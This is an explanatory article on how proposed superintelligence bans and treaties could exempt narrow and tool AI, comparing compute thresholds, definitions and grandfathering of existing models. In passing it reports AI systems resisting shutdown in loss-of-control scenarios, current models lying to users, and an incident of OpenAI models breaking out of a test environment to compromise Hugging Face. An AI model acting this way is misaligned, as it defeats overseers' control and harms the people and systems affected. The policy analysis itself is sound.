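# Exceptions for narrow and tool AI in bans on superintelligence

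## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and why does it need exceptions?

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone to build an AI system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have put forward several versions since 2025, and most come with a promise that AI for medicine, science and other bounded uses will stay legal. A provision that keeps this promise is called a carve-out, or exception. Much of the ban depends on these exceptions because it has to take effect before any superintelligence exists, when the dangerous work and the useful work have a lot in common.

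### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The Institute released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 prominent signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The count on the Institute's page now exceeds 71,000, including 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

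The signatories endorse a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Before the ban is lifted, scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The text doesn't specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how much public support would count as strong.

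A line of context above the Statement's sentence describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), writing for the Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gave a looser definition that requires outperforming everyone at only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at four tasks in five and failed at the rest would meet Hardin's definition but not the Statement's.

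The Statement stems largely from a fear of losing control of AI. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary who signed it, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that there is no technical means in sight to control systems more intelligent than people, and that such a system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve and replicate itself and resist shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 independent experts reviewed evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

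The signed sentence contains no exceptions, and on its face it needs none, because it forbids only one thing, which nobody claims to have built. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, took it to cover any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, and did not read it as a call to stop building ordinary AI (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). That is a fair reading, but it is hard to turn the sentence into a rule that an official can apply to a particular company.

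### Narrow, general-purpose, tool, agent

Advocates of exceptions often speak of "narrow AI" and "AI tools" as if the two phrases meant the same. They describe separate properties.

"Narrow" and "general-purpose" describe the range of tasks a system can do. A chess program is narrow because it can beat any grandmaster but do nothing else. ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can translate a menu, draft a complaint to a landlord and correct a spreadsheet formula. "Tool" and "agent" describe who chooses the actions. A route planner is a tool because it proposes a route and the driver decides whether to take it. An assistant that is told "book me a cheap flight on Friday", searches the airline sites, picks a fare and pays for it is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans towards goals, carry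 out tasks with many uncertain steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight".

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four real systems on both properties, among others, on scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
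| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as browser control | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

The two researchers assigned the scores using their own judgement, and they concede that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Still, it is hard to dispute that the Waymo car is narrower than the chatbot and acts with far more independence. A law that exempted narrow AI would therefore exempt the car but not the chatbot, while a law that exempted tools would come closer to doing the reverse.

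Narrowness and toolhood appeal to drafters for different reasons. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), an essay by the Institute's executive director, ties narrowness to predictability. A strong chess program may play moves that no person could foresee, but it will not start doing something other than chess. With a general-purpose system, the range of behaviour is itself uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and it developed many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Toolhood matters because a tool's output affects the world only through a person.

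Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a system could be strong on one or two of these and still be acceptable. His category of "Tool AI" includes general-purpose AI of roughly human ability, if people can guarantee control over it. Hardin's release, from the same organisation, describes the alternative to superintelligence as controllable tools "that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond", which sounds much narrower. A legislator relying on the promise of "tools" would have to ask which of the two the Institute meant.

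### Training, post-training, inference and FLOP

Most proposals regulate the making of AI systems, so the stages of making one matter.

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a process called training, the developer feeds in examples and scores the outputs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, developers of leading general-purpose models use billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training at this scale is hard to hide, which is a main reason people think a ban could be enforced.

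Post-training is any training a model receives after pre-training. A developer might train the model on a large set of radiology images to make it better at reading scans, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes much less computing power than pre-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of recent progress has come from it and from extra computation when models are used. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Post-training complicates any exemption because it can add abilities to a model after an authority has approved it, and because it can make a general model look like a specialised hospital product.

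Inference means running a trained model, as happens each time a user asks a question, without changing its weights. Developers can still get more out of the same weights by letting the model work through many intermediate steps before it answers, or by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and the ability to act in a loop. Scaffolding can turn a chatbot into an agent without further training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this point. The paper, a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, argues that once somebody has trained a system that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments must police inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. It calls for the halt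 to come before anyone trains such a system.

Drafters measure training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the time he wrote took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. The unit appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it begins, whereas nobody can reliably list a model's abilities in advance. But FLOP is only a proxy for those abilities, and the same amount of computation produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in their draft,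 would achieve in three years what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today. They would therefore restrict research on training algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

### Why the ban reaches past its target

A ban on superintelligence could be written around the term "AI", which Scher and colleagues define in their treaty to include any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning, learning or acting, whether in the physical world, in society or on computer networks. They admit that this may be too broad and needs refinement to exclude obviously safe things such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They chose a broad definition because, if a treaty covered only machine learning, researchers could look for another route to superintelligence that it didn't cover. With a definition this broad, the treaty has to state separately what it doesn't forbid.

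A ban on "superintelligence" would not cover a spellchecker, but it has a worse problem, which is that it is unclear what it would cover. In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance against technology "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and autonomously improving itself. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, says it is not currently enforceable because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when anyone will reach it. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked, "How will we know?" Rollo says he did not write it to be enforced, and wants hundreds of cities to copy it to pressure higher lawmakers to act. That may work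 politically, but it does not help identify which systems are forbidden.

Better wording would help only a little. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can test. If a system demonstrated that ability, the ban would already have failed. Article I of their draft therefore commits governments to forbid activities that materially advance towards ASI, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". In practice, officials would enforce rules on precursors, namely large training runs, certain research and concentrations of chips. The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence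 Act* takes a similar approach. It covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify into superintelligence and adds a pause on advanced AI.

The chips and algorithms that could lead to superintelligence also produce the general-purpose systems that almost a billion people use for work and study, and scientists use the same basic method to train models of proteins. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo some beneficial capabilities. They try to limit the loss by explicitly exempting "safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars. The self-driving car is the most autonomous of the four systems on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, so this exemption depends on how narrow a system is, not on whether a person chooses its actions.

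Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, raised the boundary problem early. In an exchange that thezvi records, he said he did not understand how existing research could proceed in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark has a point about campaigns, which can settle a principle first and the details later, but Ball has the stronger argument about drafting a statute. Child labour laws ended up relying on a person's age, which an inspector can check, and nobody has yet found a comparable fact about an AI system.

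### Three tests for a carve-out

An exception that is to spare useful AI without undoing the ban has to pass three tests.

To exempt narrow AI from a ban, drafters must define it closely enough that two honest readers would agree on whether a given system qualifies. Existing classifications are not yet that consistent. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree. This is probably more accurate, but it makes drafting harder because a statute needs one cut-off and their scale offers several places to put it.

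An inspector must be able to check whether a system qualifies for an exception. A developer's statement of purpose proves little, so the evidence has to come from the system itself, or from the data and computation that went into it. A system that qualifies at release may also stop qualifying later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or a new setting can considerably alter an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

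The exempt activity must also not provide a way to develop what the ban forbids. Breadth alone is a poor guide to whether it does. A system that did only machine-learning research would be narrow by almost any definition, yet Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate that research, because it could discover more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware.

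## How do the proposals separate permitted AI from prohibited AI?

A ban on superintelligence can keep useful AI legal by classifying systems according to how much computation went into them, what they can do, what they are for, or whether they combine properties that are dangerous together. Most proposals use more than one of these criteria. The definition of superintelligence settles few real cases, so a company that wanted to know what it may train next year would look at the computation limits and the lists of warning signs.

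### A limit on size, with exceptions for purpose

The most detailed draft, by Scher and colleagues, describes superintelligence in two ways. Their introduction calls it AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", while Article II of the treaty defines it by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction but couldn't write a decent novel would meet only the Article II definition.

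The paper favors limiting AI by capability in principle, but it proposes a treaty that limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training. Developers may train with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, open their code and data to the treaty's technical body, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. As a precedent for a numerical limit, the paper cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and so avoided arguments about what counted as a large bomb.

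The paper estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,000 of these chips would pass the lower limit in under three hours and the upper one in about twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited its training.

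The treaty's counting rules close some loopholes. A "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over a model's settings, so a developer can't avoid the limit by calling the work something else. Developers often use less precise arithmetic to save time, but this doesn't shrink the count, because the limit applies to the higher of two ways of counting operations.

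Post-training has its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they intend it for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many have weights that anyone can download. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but they can stop large modifications. However, the treaty defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, so the limit also applies to new models. A company that pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning would stay below the main ceiling but break the post-training limit. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and adding one phrase would fix it.

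Because Article II presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, the authorities don't have to prove intent, a common weakness of bans based on purpose. The paper compares its draft with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently in combat. A country that developed a laser for some other use and found that it also blinded people would not have broken that rule. Scher and colleagues wanted wording that would also prevent developers from creating superintelligence by accident. However, the presumption also applies to developers with harmless aims. A hospital group that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model for reading scans, without permission, would be in the same legal position as a laboratory racing to build superintelligence, and could not rebut the presumption under Article II.

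Article IV(4) allows exceptions based on purpose. The technical body may authorise them for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can either allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. A self-driving car company is therefore eligible for an exception, but the technical body must grant it. Members of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, can veto the grant. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, instead requires the approval of two-thirds of a 15-member council. It appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

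The list specifies uses but does not require the system to be narrow. A company could train a general chatbot with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sell it to hospitals as a diagnostic assistant and apply under "medical technology". The paragraph contains no test for generality, so the Director-General would have to spot the problem and refuse. Scher and colleagues do consider generality in their rules for research, where they want to stop work that leads to more capable general models while still allowing work on narrow ones. Applying the same condition to the training carve-outs would make sense.

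A further rule could restrict scientific AI more than chatbots. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and Article IV does not exempt carved-out activities from this rule. A developer could train another medium-sized language model with methods that everyone already knows, but a laboratory that invented a new kind of network for analyzing proteins would have to wait for the technical body to add it to the list.

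### A combination of three properties

Aguirre separates permitted from prohibited AI by the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he also uses to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks the usual phrase "human-level AI" is too vague because it doesn't specify which humans the system has to match or at which tasks. He defines full AGI as having all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

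He focuses on the combination because it is what makes humans so effective and what would allow digital systems to replace them wholesale. Taking away one property at a time shows why he tolerates systems with only two. A racing drone can fly itself faster than any human pilot, but it can only race. It has autonomy and intelligence within its field, and its lack of generality limits the damage it could do. A chatbot that answers a lawyer's questions about any area of law is general and intelligent, but the lawyer decides what to file. An assistant that could run all kinds of errands by itself, but was worse at them than most people, would make a lot of mistakes, and people could generally notice and stop it.

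These cases are not equally safe, because some properties are much easier to add than others. Aguirre describes narrow AI as a system that needs retraining for each new task. The drone's owner would have to retrain it on different data to make it do anything else. The chatbot lacks only autonomy, and a programmer can supply much of that with scaffolding, without changing the model. A rule that tolerates any two properties therefore gives the same legal status to a system that would need a large research project to gain the third and one that would need only a software update. A better rule would also consider how hard it is to add the missing property.

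*The International AI Safety Report 2026* classed AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks. Aguirre's standard, which depends on what a model can already do, could still class it as narrow if the adaptation takes further training. Legislators would have to specify whether a model's ability to learn new tasks counts.

Aguirre's plan uses the three properties to determine liability, and separately puts hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness, while developers of more limited and controllable systems would get "safe harbors". He would also regulate AI in tiers, which raises the question of who assigns a system to a tier. He requires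 tool AI to be controllable to a degree that matches its capability, which amounts to a fourth condition. A narrow tool that is very capable but weakly controlled could fail this condition.

This proposal explains better than the others why some AI is dangerous and some isn't. It would be hard to enforce without the caps, because "high" autonomy and "high" generality are matters of judgement. A developer charged with combining all three properties would argue that one of them was only moderate.

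### A US bill with several lines

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills are in committee.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but the definition varies between accounts. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".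 The Standard, writing after the introduction, uses "most fields". The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without specifying a range of domains.

The most likely explanation is that the sponsors tightened the definition in September and some reporters shortened it. The sponsors may also have worded it loosely from the start. On 3 September, the day of the summary, Sanders's office spoke of systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

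The wording makes a large practical difference. If cognitive work were divided into 100 domains, a model that equals a competent person in 40 of them and does worse in the other 60 could count as superintelligence under the wording of 3 September, because it "matches" human performance across what many judges would call a broad range. Under the later wording, it would have to beat people in at least 51 domains. The first version could plausibly cover AI that companies already sell. The second is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, though it doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average person or the best expert. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does specify this, by referring to outperforming "all humans".

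The summary also covers AI that could plan and carry out a seizure of power from humanity, for instance by toppling or weakening the US government. The model treaty's definition is similar but narrower, because it requires the ability to destroy humanity. Since an ability of this kind is enough on its own, a system that was poor at most cognitive tasks but very good at a few dangerous ones could still be illegal.

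The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), reports that it would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. If "deceive humans" meant any ability to mislead someone, the ban would cover most chatbots, since, as Scher and colleagues note, current models sometimes lie to their users. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, because the bill separately places a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would have little purpose if those systems were already banned. The term must therefore have a higher threshold than its everyday meaning, and developers would need to know what that threshold is.

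The House bill's pause would cover advanced AI systems, which The Standard reports are generally those whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute these models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

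The sponsors' summary and release don't mention an exemption for medicine, science or narrow AI, and Roll Call and The Standard don't report one. A short summary might leave out a minor clause, but the sponsors had good political reasons to advertise an exemption if they had written one. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". He seems to be relying on the threshold, which excludes smaller systems without naming them.

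Under the pause, a laboratory could still train a medical model from scratch with modest computation. But a hospital could not fine-tune a large general model to read X-rays, because the pause forbids fine-tuning covered systems. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would be more lenient. It would let a hospital fine-tune an existing model of any size without asking permission, as long as the fine-tuning used less than 10²² FLOP.

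### A testing threshold and the spread of numbers

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938*, it would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply. The programme would cover systems that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Congress Docket, another tracking site, summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as including both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. This is closer to Aguirre's combination than to the Sanders-Casar bill, under which a system could qualify as superintelligence without any autonomy.

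The bill is a useful comparison because its threshold determines which systems need testing. If the threshold is misplaced, a company does some extra paperwork or one system goes untested. In a ban, the same mistake makes a useful system illegal, which probably helps explain why the proposals' thresholds are so far apart.

| Training computation | Proposal | Consequence above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
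| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Advance report and inspectors' approval |
| 10²³ FLOP, post-training only | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban, unless the technical body grants a carve-out |
| 10²⁵ operations | Sanders-Casar bill | Pause, then government approval |
| 10²⁶ operations | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Mandatory testing |

As algorithms improve, each of these thresholds would permit more capable systems. If the computation needed for a given ability continues to fall by a factor of three each year, the Secretary would have to lower the Sanders-Casar threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering systems of the same ability. The bill provides for annual adjustment. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need both a rule from the Secretary of Energy and the approval of Congress, a process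 likely to be slower than algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would let their Director-General change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree.

### Four systems, four answers

Four hypothetical systems make the disagreements easier to see. A university trains a protein-structure predictor with 10²³ FLOP, and a carmaker trains a self-driving system with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both sizes chosen only for illustration. An AI company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Aguirre's estimate for leading models when he wrote. The company then turns the chatbot into a coding agent by adding scaffolding, with no further training. All three developers start after the rules take effect and have no special permission.

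| System | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre's three properties | Sanders-Casar bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Needs approval | Legal, because it is narrow | Legal, unless it helps design weapons | No testing |
| Self-driving system | Illegal without a carve-out | Legal, because it is narrow | Legal | No testing |
| Chatbot | Illegal to train | Legal if people can control it | Paused, and perhaps banned under the wording of 3 September | No testing |
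| Coding agent | Illegal to train the model, but no separate limit on the scaffolding | Closest to the forbidden combination | Paused, and perhaps banned as a precursor | No testing |

The proposals mostly agree if only their definitions of superintelligence are applied. The protein predictor and the car are not superintelligent under any of the definitions. The chatbot and the agent come close only under the summary of 3 September, where matching people across a broad range is enough. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from the different limits on training computation. The rest comes from Aguirre's three properties, which do not depend on size, and from the Sanders-Casar rules on precursors.

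Scher and colleagues cite self-driving vehicles as an example of safe AI that should have a carve-out, but their treaty treats the self-driving system most strictly. The carmaker's 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run would be illegal until the technical body granted an exemption. The Sanders-Casar bill appears to have no exemption for cars, but the carmaker could go ahead because its run is a fifth of the bill's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The bill's higher limit therefore helps the carmaker more than the treaty's possible exemption. That would change if driving systems grew past 10²⁵ FLOP, since the treaty would at least let the carmaker apply for an exemption.

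The protein predictor shows a weakness in using narrowness as a sign of safety. Aguirre's test permits it because it does one kind of thing. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, its legality depends on whether it could "uplift" the design of a biological weapon, however narrow it is. Casar said in Orlando Advocate that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons. A model that only predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence would probably be allowed, while one that designs new proteins would be less likely to be. The bill is right to treat this risk separately from generality, because a narrow system can also help someone make a pathogen.

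Aguirre's test would allow the chatbot as long as people could control it, but the treaty would make it illegal to train. Much of this difference comes from the proposals' aims. Aguirre wants to permit general tools of roughly human ability, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from improving at all, because they don't know how much improvement would be too much. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models, under separate rules.

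The proposals differ most on the coding agent. Adding scaffolding moves the chatbot towards Aguirre's forbidden combination because it lets the chatbot take a long series of actions by itself. The bill's sponsors also worry about this kind of system. Casar mentioned "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and The Standard reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A coding agent that writes machine-learning software might well be one of them.

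The treaty's training limits don't cover turning a chatbot into an agent through scaffolding, because scaffolding uses no training computation. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. An engineer could therefore take an older model with public weights, give it memory and tools, and let it work in a loop for days without carrying out any training run. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. If it comes too late, someone will have to write rules about what people may build around existing models.

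## What would happen to the general-purpose language models already in use?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit none of the usual exceptions. They are too general to count as narrow, and they become harder to call tools as developers give them web browsers, files and permission to act without supervision. A ban that exempted only narrow AI would outlaw the AI that most people use. Most drafters want to avoid that, so they rely on grandfathering, which allows things that were lawful before a rule took effect to continue afterwards.

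Legislators could leave these models running but forbid further training, permit improvement up to a ceiling on what the models can do, order developers to remove particular dangerous abilities, or withdraw the models. A translator who uses a chatbot every day would barely notice a ban on further training at first. Under a ceiling, her chatbot would improve until it reached the ceiling. After a removal order, it might fail at requests it used to handle, and after a withdrawal she would need another way to work.

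The drafts mix these treatments. Scher and colleagues would mostly freeze existing models. Aguirre accepts general tools of roughly human ability if people can control them, which is closer to a ceiling. Sanders and Casar combine a temporary freeze with removal, and would require the destruction of anything that counts as superintelligence.

### Keeping the old models and freezing them

By Scher and colleagues' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would let them stay in use but cap further training at 10²³ FLOP. For many of them there is little alternative to continued use, because no government can recall weights that have been copied around the world. The treaty counts any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, so a developer couldn't resume an old model's pre-training under the higher pre-training limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 ×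 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the largest permitted run would add only 2 to 2.5% to their training computation.

Users would keep their chatbots, but the data centres running them would be monitored. Under the treaty, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking and allow fewer inspections.

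The drafters considered a harsher version in which governments would decommission the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. The drafters chose the more permissive version partly to preserve the safe use of existing models, and they acknowledge that it may not strike the best balance.

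Grandfathering has two drawbacks that the drafters could reduce but probably not remove. First, it encourages companies to rush, because a company could run a huge model indefinitely if it finished training the week before the treaty took effect, but would have to stop training if it needed another week. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by choosing a cut-off date in the past. Second, it favors companies that already have large models. A new company limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have to compete with older models trained with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

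It is also unclear whether the existing models are safe enough to keep. Scher and colleagues designed their plan for a world in which nobody has yet trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, and they warned in late 2025 that delay could undermine it. In a September 2026 release in Orlando Advocate, the sponsors asserted that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI". These are campaign claims, and a model that speeds up research may still be far from automating it. However, MeriTalk describes incidents that the companies disclosed, including one in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case for letting every existing model run without new controls is weaker than when the treaty's drafters made it.

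### Why a frozen model can still improve

A ceiling on post-training compute blocks some improvements but not others, such as fine-tuning that needs only 1,000 examples from a stronger model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if each example were 10,000 tokens long and the developer went through the set ten times. The treaty requires no approval below 10²² FLOP, more than 200 times that amount.

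A freeze leaves the strongest existing model running, so developers could keep training weaker models on its answers. The weaker models would probably close much of the gap, though imitation alone is unlikely to take them far past the model they imitate.

More compute-intensive post-training would exceed the treaty's ceiling. DeepSeek built R1, which reasons at length before it answers, by further training its earlier model V3. The published training compute totals for the two models differ by roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are rounded, so the true gap could be much smaller, but the treaty would probably have prevented this further training.

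The treaty's ceilings don't count computation at run time, although run-time computation and post-training account for a growing share of recent progress. A model that spends 50,000 tokens on a proof instead of 500 uses about a hundred times as much computation with the same weights. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series, an early family of reasoning models, as a sign that AI may be moving away from the conditions their plan depends on.

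The software around a model also affects how well it performs. On a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with a standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A freeze on training would have allowed all of that improvement.

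### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

New models would also improve under a fixed limit, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold gain each year. The table shows how much computation a developer would need today to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in later years. It includes both the threefold rate and an assumed sixfold rate to show how sensitive the result is to the rate of improvement.

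| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

After three years at the threefold rate, a lawful new model would be about as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is within the range Aguirre estimated for the leading chatbots when he wrote. At the sixfold rate, it would match one that takes 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above his range.

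The lower limit would also become less effective over time. After a little over four years of threefold annual gains, or about two and a half years of sixfold ones, an unmonitored run of just under 10²² FLOP would produce what 10²⁴ FLOP produces today. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, from 16 chips now to five after one year of threefold gains and less than one chip after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

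Governments could lower the limits instead, but that would hurt the narrow systems that the exceptions are supposed to protect. To offset three years of threefold annual gains, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The hypothetical university that trains a protein-structure predictor with 10²³ FLOP now needs only approval under the treaty, but it would need an exception under the lowered ceiling.

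Scher and colleagues would slow algorithmic gains by prohibiting the research that advances general AI. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough that governments could interview them and whistleblowers could expose violations. An unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would also be evidence of forbidden research.

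If the limits on research halved the pace, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold. After three years, the 10²⁴ cap would then allow what takes 5.2 × 10²⁴ today, about a fifth of the figure without the limits. Halving the pace of a sixfold yearly gain would give about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The research ban therefore matters at least as much as the exact number in the treaty, and it is harder to enforce, since a person can work on an algorithm without a data centre. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret could undo much of what the ban had achieved.

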